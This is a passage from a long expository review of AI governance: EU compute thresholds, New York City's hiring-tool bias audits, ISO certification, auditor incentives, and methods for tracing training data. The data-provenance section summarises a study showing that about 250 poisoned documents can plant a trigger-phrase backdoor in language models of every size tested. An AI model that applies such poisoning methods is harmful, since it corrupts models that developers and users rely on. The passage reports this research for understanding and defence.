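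The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for instance by submitting forecast test results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, since it treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk. It can also place a less heavily trained model in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

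The Commission uses a much lower figure to help identify general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only a guide. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

### Calculating training compute

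For many large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two for making a prediction and about four for calculating how to adjust the parameter. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

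Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

*C* ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The model is above the EU's threshold but well below 10^26, the figure in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. The Commission allows a 30 per cent margin of error, which would not change the result. A model half the size, trained on the same data, would come to 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold.

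Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of the European Commission's examples uses a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 per cent use. At those figures, 10,000 chips would take about six weeks to train the larger model.

Because the 10^23 threshold combines size and data in one number, a smaller model can exceed it while a larger one does not. Among the Commission's unnamed examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is below the threshold, while one with 600 million is above it because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

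The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model that the new model learned to imitate, a technique called distillation.

### The argument over compute thresholds

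Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes one of the fullest cases for such thresholds and recommends them as an initial filter. More training compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm, and compute is easier to measure than harm. A regulator can use compute to pick out the models that deserve attention, then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what their developers should do. Evaluations alone would be harder to use as the filter, because they require a trained model and every candidate would have to be tested.

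The timing matters especially to those who want governments to be able to halt dangerous projects. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute as an objective measure that allows early intervention. Another advantage is that a small company is unlikely to cross the 10^25 threshold by accident, since training a model at that level would cost tens of millions by the European Commission's estimate.

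The best place for the line depends on which mistake a regulator fears more. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), summarizing Heim and Koessler's analysis, describes 10^24 as the most cautious choice but says it might burden developers unnecessarily. Models at 10^25, which was then the frontier, might already be dangerous, and those above 10^26 would have new capabilities that are hard to predict.

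In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the researcher Sara Hooker argued instead that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds as governments had written them were shortsighted and likely to fail. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so setting a fixed threshold implies more knowledge than regulators have.

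The most direct problem with compute thresholds is that training becomes more efficient. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) cites sparse training, which avoids part of the computation, and better model designs as reasons to think thresholds are futile. If new methods make training five times as efficient, a developer can match an older 10^25 model with 2 × 10^24 operations and stay well below the threshold. Regulators could instead use "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better methods, but they would then have to estimate the improvement and would lose much of the simplicity that made compute attractive. Distillation creates a similar gap, since a small model can acquire some of a larger one's abilities without the larger one's training being included in its count.

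Reasoning at run time weakens the link further. Since 2024, developers have released models that work through a problem at length before answering and often do better with more computation per question. The EU counts computation that improves a model before deployment, which includes the training that teaches it to reason but not the computation it later uses to answer users. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ greatly in capability.

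Outsiders also have trouble checking the training compute totals. *Data-Centric AI Governance* found that most well-known commercial developers did not publish theirs, so it relied on estimates such as 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 3.9 × 10^24 for Claude 2. The Commission can check more easily because providers above the threshold have to report their figures to it.

These objections weaken compute as a measure of danger more than as a filter. In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold mainly obliges a developer to test its model, manage the risks and report incidents, which is close to the role that Heim and Koessler proposed. The filter can still catch outdated models as computing gets cheaper and miss capable ones as methods improve. The provider of an outdated model can contest its classification, but a capable model below the threshold enters the class only if someone shows that it belongs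 there.

The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission called compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, and said it might use benchmarks to identify general-purpose models. The systemic-risk threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, even after amendments had changed much of the rest of the Act.

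## 2021 to 2025: the first mandatory audits and management certificates

New York City requires outside audits of some hiring software that EU law leaves to self-assessment. The city's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

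The law followed troubled attempts to make the city's own algorithms more transparent. Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the bill in early 2020, and the city enacted it in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, delayed its start twice while writing the detailed rules. The theory, much like the one behind model cards, was that if job seekers could see which tools were biased, they could avoid the employers that used them, and employers would want fairer tools.

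### The impact ratio

The main figure in a Local Law 144 audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The selection rates are 30 per cent and 20 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

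US agencies have traditionally judged such figures by the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. In the example, the tool would have to advance at least 240 women to reach 0.8. The rule is only a rough guide and can neither prove nor rule out unlawful discrimination.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs instead of hiring everyone above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the ratio is 6/14, or 0.43. The law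 doesn't require the auditor to report the second ratio.

### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144's largest omission is a pass mark. The law requires employers only to measure and disclose the impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but different agencies enforce them. Without a pass mark, the New York "bias audit" is closer to a test than to an audit in the ISO/IEC sense.

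The law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. It lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which in practice often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. It places its duties on employers, although most of them lease their tools from vendors that hold the training data and the working parts of the software. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

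Employers have even more control over whether the law applies to them. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. A company that gives its ranking software's score 40 per cent of the weight and the interview 30 per cent therefore needs an audit, while a company that uses the same software but reverses those weights does not. In the EU, the software's ranking function would make it high-risk at both companies.

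### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues tested how much of this a job seeker could find. They started with employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, added leading internship providers and employers already known to have published audits, and drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the employers' websites and their profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

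They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can tell whether most employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot count the employers that do not comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

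Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, so the published ratios may partly reflect which audits employers chose to post, not only how fair the tools were. The researchers found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, but they couldn't establish why.

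An employer could rationally choose to hide a bad result. One continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500), and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Publishing a low ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence, and the law offers the employer no protection in return. A pass mark would not remove this incentive by itself, because an employer could still hide a failed audit.

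The law may still have had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. It is unknown whether this made hiring there fairer, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for human recruiters.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from 11 known auditors. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year.

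In this larger collection, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in this group, so the figure conflicts less with the earlier study than it appears to. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

Many of the figures are poor evidence about the employer that published them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may contain little or none of its own data. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. One audit used applicants' scores generated by a random number function, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

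Missing data is a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and those applicants don't count towards the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

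At both limits, all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The tool rejected all of them at the lower limit and selected all of them at the upper limit.

Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, for a published ratio of 0.90, and another 300 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 300 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 270/1,300, or about 21 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If all 300 were women whom it advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.46. Under this method, which the researchers acknowledge rests on an extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios for which they had the necessary figures could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent, which still makes a reassuring result uncertain.

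### The state checks the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the system "ineffective".

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff found one likely reason when they called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools. The helpline misrouted 75 per cent of the calls, so they never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

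DCWP had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems, some involving the auditors' independence, the data or how employers had posted the results. DCWP had made little use of its own investigation workbook or of the help available from the city's technology office.

Even the stricter count covers only employers that published audits, because the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to start its own investigations. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could start them but rarely did.

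DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the handling of complaints and to examine audits more closely. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, because outsiders can't see violations of this law and there would be little evidence even if many employers broke it. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, expect enforcement to become more structured.

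There are signs that it may. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget at DCWP, a new research division and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own, which takes effect in October 2027. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the Connecticut law requires notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits. Connecticut courts may still consider a company's bias testing in discrimination suits.

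### Certificates for management systems

While New York was requiring audits of individual tools, international standards bodies were writing a standard for organisations that make or use AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. An organisation can pay an outside body to certify that it meets the requirements.

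To qualify, a company has to define which parts of its business the management system covers and write an AI policy. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, decide how to treat those risks, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, including one on recording the provenance of data. The company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

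A certificate means that the certifier examined a sample of evidence and found that the management system met these requirements, not that any model is safe. For example, a developer that finds its model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice may satisfy the standard if it records the risk, assigns someone to manage it, adds a warning and formally accepts the remaining risk, even if an outside doctor would consider the model unfit for release. The certifier would object if the developer had skipped its own risk assessment, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum rate of dangerous answers.

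The certificate still has some value for a later auditor, because a company with a working management system probably knows which models it runs, who is responsible for them and where the data came from.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The general standard requires certifiers to audit a new client in two stages, return at least once a year and renew the certificate every three years. It also bars them from certifying a management system they advised the client on. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, mainly that the people who carry out audits and decide on certificates understand the technology and its risks. It also addresses how much time an audit needs, which matters because certifiers could otherwise win clients by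 offering quick, cheap audits.

Large companies sought certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 was ready. Amazon's cloud division announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025, and Microsoft obtained one for its 365 Copilot assistant later that year. Buyers have to check a certificate's scope, because a company can have just one of its products certified.

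### When the audited company picks and pays the auditor

Companies choose and pay the New York auditors and ISO certifiers who examine them, and decide whether to hire them again the next year. An auditor known for being strict may therefore lose clients to a more lenient one, even if nobody asks for a false report. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "opinion shopping", in which a company tries several auditors until it finds one with a favourable view.

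Local Law 144 requires that the auditor have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the audit fee doesn't count as a stake. Accreditation and the ban on certifying one's own advice deal with incompetence and the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the client still decides who gets the next contract.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three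 years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid on average about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the others under the old one.

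| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats |

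The researchers also had engineers repeat some readings at plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors, to measure how honest the auditors were. They found that 29 per cent of audit readings at these plants falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very low reading. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, a fall of 23 percentage points.

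Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying it. The difference therefore didn't come only from honest auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a modest fall relative to the usual variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

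Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors could have kept the higher fees without doing better work, and repeat measurements would have done less if plants could still reward lenient auditors with the next contract. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right.

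### How far the result carries over to AI

The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Their diagnosis carries over best, since they name certification under ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, as another market in which the client chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's auditors had to hold qualifications and renew their certification, much as AI certifiers have to show competence, but these rules did not keep them honest. Competence requirements like those in ISO/IEC 42006 are therefore unlikely to solve the payment problem by themselves.

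The remedy would suit New York's bias audits fairly well. The city could charge employers a set fee, assign auditors at random and have a second auditor recalculate a sample of the ratios. Two competent auditors with the same applicant records should get the same ratios, so this check would be easier than measuring a chimney's smoke again on a different day. But the remedy would not address employers that never commission an audit. In Gujarat, around 30 per cent of the plants filed no report in a given year, and the new system made no significant difference to that share.

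More accurate audits would also put less pressure on employers than on the plants. The regulator punished plants that exceeded a numerical limit, so a truthful report could lead to a penalty. Under Local Law 144, DCWP does not penalize an employer for truthfully reporting a ratio of 0.67. Before the city could expect a similar response, it would need a pass mark or a dependable way to refer low ratios to the agencies that enforce discrimination law.

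A second certifier could repeat part of an audit for a management certificate, but it would often be reviewing a judgement, such as whether a risk assessment was thorough enough. Two honest certifiers might disagree, so tying their pay to agreement could reward guessing the other's view. Reviewers can still check a random sample of audits, as long as they look for skipped work and missing evidence instead of expecting identical conclusions.

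Such a scheme would be hardest to apply to audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same job. A developer may also resist opening its systems to an auditor it didn't choose. Random assignment would have little effect with only two or three qualified auditors, but a central fund and repeat checks could still make them less dependent on the developer. An oversight board of the kind proposed in 2026 could run the fund and the checks if it had the money and legal power.

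## 2023 to 2025: methods for tracing training data

An auditor can trace a model's behaviour to its training data only if someone kept a record of that data. Developers had been able to use datasheets for such records since 2018. From 2023, researchers who examined widely used datasets found missing licences, withdrawn permissions and illegal images. Others worked on ways to trace data, including standard labels and cryptographic proofs.

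### Missing licences and withdrawn consent

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, which trains a general model further, for example to follow instructions. The researchers looked for the licence that each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the one listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where developers find datasets.

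Depending on the site, 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets had no licence listed. By reading the original papers and project pages, the researchers cut that share to 30 per cent. They also found that the sites made the terms look too permissive in 16 to 29 per cent of cases. Most of these were omissions, where a site listed no licence although the creators had restricted the use of their data. Outright errors were rarer, but on Hugging Face, 122 datasets (about 7 per cent) had a label allowing commercial use that the creators had ruled out. Contributors had often confused the licence for a project's code with the licence for its data.

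A dataset's licence also doesn't show what the owners of the underlying web pages wanted. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains used in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large public collections of web text. They used archived copies to track each site's terms of service and robots.txt file from January 2016 to April 2024. Site owners use robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site, but crawlers can ignore the request.

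Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of text from sites whose robots.txt files fully excluded at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent. Among the largest and most actively maintained sites, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year. These figures include sites that blocked only one organisation. Among C4's largest sites, for example, 25.9 per cent of the text came from sites that fully excluded OpenAI's crawlers, and 4.1 per cent from sites that fully excluded Meta's. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4.

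Consent depends on who collected the data and when. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of images and captions drawn from the web archive Common Crawl. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, yet the researchers found its crawler named in about 353,000 of the sites' robots.txt files. They suspect that owners withdrew consent after Common Crawl had copied their pages. To show whether an owner allowed the copying, a record needs the page's address, the date it was copied and the site's rules on that date.

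### Abuse images and planted documents

LAION-5B is an index of links to billions of online images, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They compared its images with fingerprints of known abuse images, searched for similar images and used automated classifiers. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the researchers found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

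LAION, the organisation behind the index, took it offline. It republished the index in 2024 with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports. Removing the links did not change models already trained on the images. The Stanford researchers could check the data only because LAION had made its index public. Outsiders could not have run the same check on a company's private dataset.

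Someone can also put harmful material into training data on purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents an attacker would need to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre).

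Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This worked with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Others had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

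Gibberish is a fairly mild harm, and the team didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally add. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

The result is still a problem for auditors who check data by sampling it. The malicious documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If every document were that long, the dataset for the 13-billion-parameter model would hold about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 1.6 per cent chance of including any of the 250 malicious ones. An auditor with good records of the data's sources could instead concentrate on those that the public can edit.

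### Labels and bills of materials

Standard labels make such records easier to search and compare. *Data Provenance Standards* (2023), by the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, proposes eight fields and a unique identifier for each dataset. The entries below are for an invented collection of customer-service calls.

| Field | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Source | A phone company's support desk |
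| Legal rights | Licensed for model training, not for resale |
| Privacy and protection | Names and account numbers removed |
| Generation date | January to June 2024 |
| Data type | Text |
| Generation method | Software transcribed the calls |
| Intended use and restrictions | Customer-service models, not credit decisions |
| Lineage | Filtered version of an earlier dataset, with its identifier |

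Nineteen organisations, including IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, helped write version 1.0.0 of the standards, which the Alliance published in July 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a committee to refine them would first meet in April 2025 at OASIS Open, a standards organisation. According to OASIS Open's *Data Provenance (DPS) TC*, the Alliance's framework is part of Hugging Face's model cards.

A bill of materials goes further than a label by connecting datasets to the models trained on them. Software companies already use such lists of components to find every product affected by a faulty piece of code. CycloneDX, a format from the security nonprofit OWASP, added support for machine-learning models and datasets in 2023. SPDX 3.0, which the Linux Foundation released in 2024, has separate profiles for AI models and datasets and can record which datasets a developer used to train a model. If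 the phone company's calls turned out to include recordings made without consent, a developer could search its bills of materials for every model trained on those calls.

These formats make a record readable by software, but they don't ensure that it is accurate. A developer that copies a wrong licence from Hugging Face into a bill of materials passes the error on to everyone who relies on the bill.

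### What a hash tree proves

A signed manifest lists the files in a dataset with a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each. The developer signs the list digitally so that others can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, condenses the whole list into one hash. Suppose a dataset has four documents, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, and *H* is the function that computes a hash. The developer:

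1. hashes each document, to get *a* = *H*(*A*), *b* = *H*(*B*), *c* = *H*(*C*) and *d* = *H*(*D*);
2. hashes the results in pairs, to get *ab* = *H*(*a*, *b*) and *cd* = *H*(*c*, *d*);
3. hashes those two together, to get the root, *H*(*ab*, *cd*);
4. signs and publishes the root before training.

Suppose *C* is a newspaper article, and the newspaper later asks whether it was in the dataset. The developer sends the newspaper two hashes, *d* and *ab*. The newspaper computes *c* from its own copy of the article, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, and combines that with *ab* to get a root. If this matches the published root, the article was in the dataset, word for word. The newspaper never sees the other documents. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of documents it can hold, so for a billion documents the developer would need to send only about 30 hashes.

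Proving that an article was not in the dataset is harder. The developer could reveal all four document hashes, and the newspaper could check that its article's hash was missing. For a large dataset, the developer can sort the hashes before building the tree, then show that the two hashes on either side of where the article's hash would be are next to each other. But both methods rule out only an exact copy. If the dataset contained the article with one comma moved, its hash would be entirely different and the proof of absence would still succeed. The Stanford researchers avoided part of this problem with PhotoDNA, a tool that gives similar images similar fingerprints.

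The tree also can't show that the developer obtained *C* lawfully or described its source correctly. It doesn't show that the model was trained on exactly this dataset either, so the developer could publish a root for four documents and then train on five.

### Checking the record against the model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of which data produced a model. The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

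In the procedure that requires less computation, the developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The procedure combines several checks.

The developer first uses the dataset's hashes to generate a random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the training data. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order. This makes it very hard for a developer to finish training and then invent another dataset that would fit the same model.

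The verifier then looks for traces of recent memorisation. A model usually predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. The measure is:

*M* = average loss on unseen texts − loss on the document

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. *M* is the average loss on unseen texts minus the loss on a given document, so if those losses are 3.2 and 3.0, *M* is 0.2. If a developer trained on certain documents between the seventh and eighth checkpoints, as it claims, *M* across a sample of those documents should jump at the eighth checkpoint and then fade. If there is no jump, the developer may have skipped the data or made up the checkpoint.

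The verifier reruns suspicious stretches of training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the resulting model with the developer's. The two will not match exactly, because hardware introduces small differences.

Choi and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. The memorisation checks, run on 1 per cent of the data, added about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training, not counting any repeated training. The checks detected a simulated case in which a developer had joined two different training runs together, and helped detect skipped data.

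Secret additions are harder to catch because the verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. In one experiment, the researchers added undisclosed computer code to a single stretch of training, increasing its data by 5 per cent. The memorisation check showed nothing unusual, but the model had changed more than expected over that stretch, and repeating the training revealed the difference. A smaller addition could escape detection. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, so it would probably miss the 250 documents in the poisoning experiment.

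The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's most closely guarded secrets. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, because the data from those attempts doesn't exist before training begins. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the related problem of verifying that a developer did *not* train on a given dataset as a topic for future research.

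### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving a statement about hidden information without revealing the information, so it could remove the need to share secrets. In principle, a developer could prove that it produced a model by running a stated procedure on only the dataset behind a published root, while keeping the model and the data private.

The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proof, which has to cover the calculations in every training step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected the published figures in *zkLLMPoT*. A system called Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove one step for an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters, and another, ZKAudit, needed 328 seconds a step for a network with 3.5 million. The GPT-2 run in Choi and colleagues' experiment had 18,000 steps. Proving that many steps one after another at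 Kaizen's speed would take about six months, and GPT-2 is twelve times as large as the network in the Kaizen measurement.

Newer systems are faster because they prove less. With zkLLMPoT, the developer first commits to a finished model. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up measurements of separate operations rather than timing complete proofs. The method stops a developer from tuning its model to the test or swapping in another model, but it proves nothing about the training data.

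*ZKPROV* (2025) addresses where data came from and reports a proving time of 843 milliseconds for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The test covered fine-tuning on only 800 medical examples, whereas a large model's original training uses trillions of tokens. None of the systems in Liang and colleagues' comparison proves the complete training of a large language model.

### Testing a finished model for its training data

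Writers and publishers usually have no access to a developer's records, but they can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a document was in its training data. The simplest version checks whether the model predicts the document unusually well. Researchers often score these tests by the chance that they rank a random training document above a random unseen one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

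Early tests scored around 0.8, but many of the benchmarks had a serious flaw. One used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training documents and articles from after 2023 as the unseen ones, so a test could do well by recognising how old an article was. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that only counted words, without using the model, and identified 94.7 per cent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the newer ones.

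Wang and colleagues tested six published methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. They used partly trained versions of Pythia, a family of research models with public training data. For each model, they compared texts it had already seen with texts that came later in the same shuffled order, so the two groups differed only by chance. None of the methods did significantly better than guessing on any of the models, which had between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

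Stronger tests compare the model with similar models trained without the document. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of these reference models. Their tests did better than guessing but scored below 0.7 under typical conditions, in which a model sees each document once. The tests worked better when the model saw documents more than once. For one small model, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers halved the dataset and trained on it twice. Few publishers could afford to train even one reference model of the necessary size.

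Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to an ideal test. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The institute had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, so the researchers had an almost perfect comparison.

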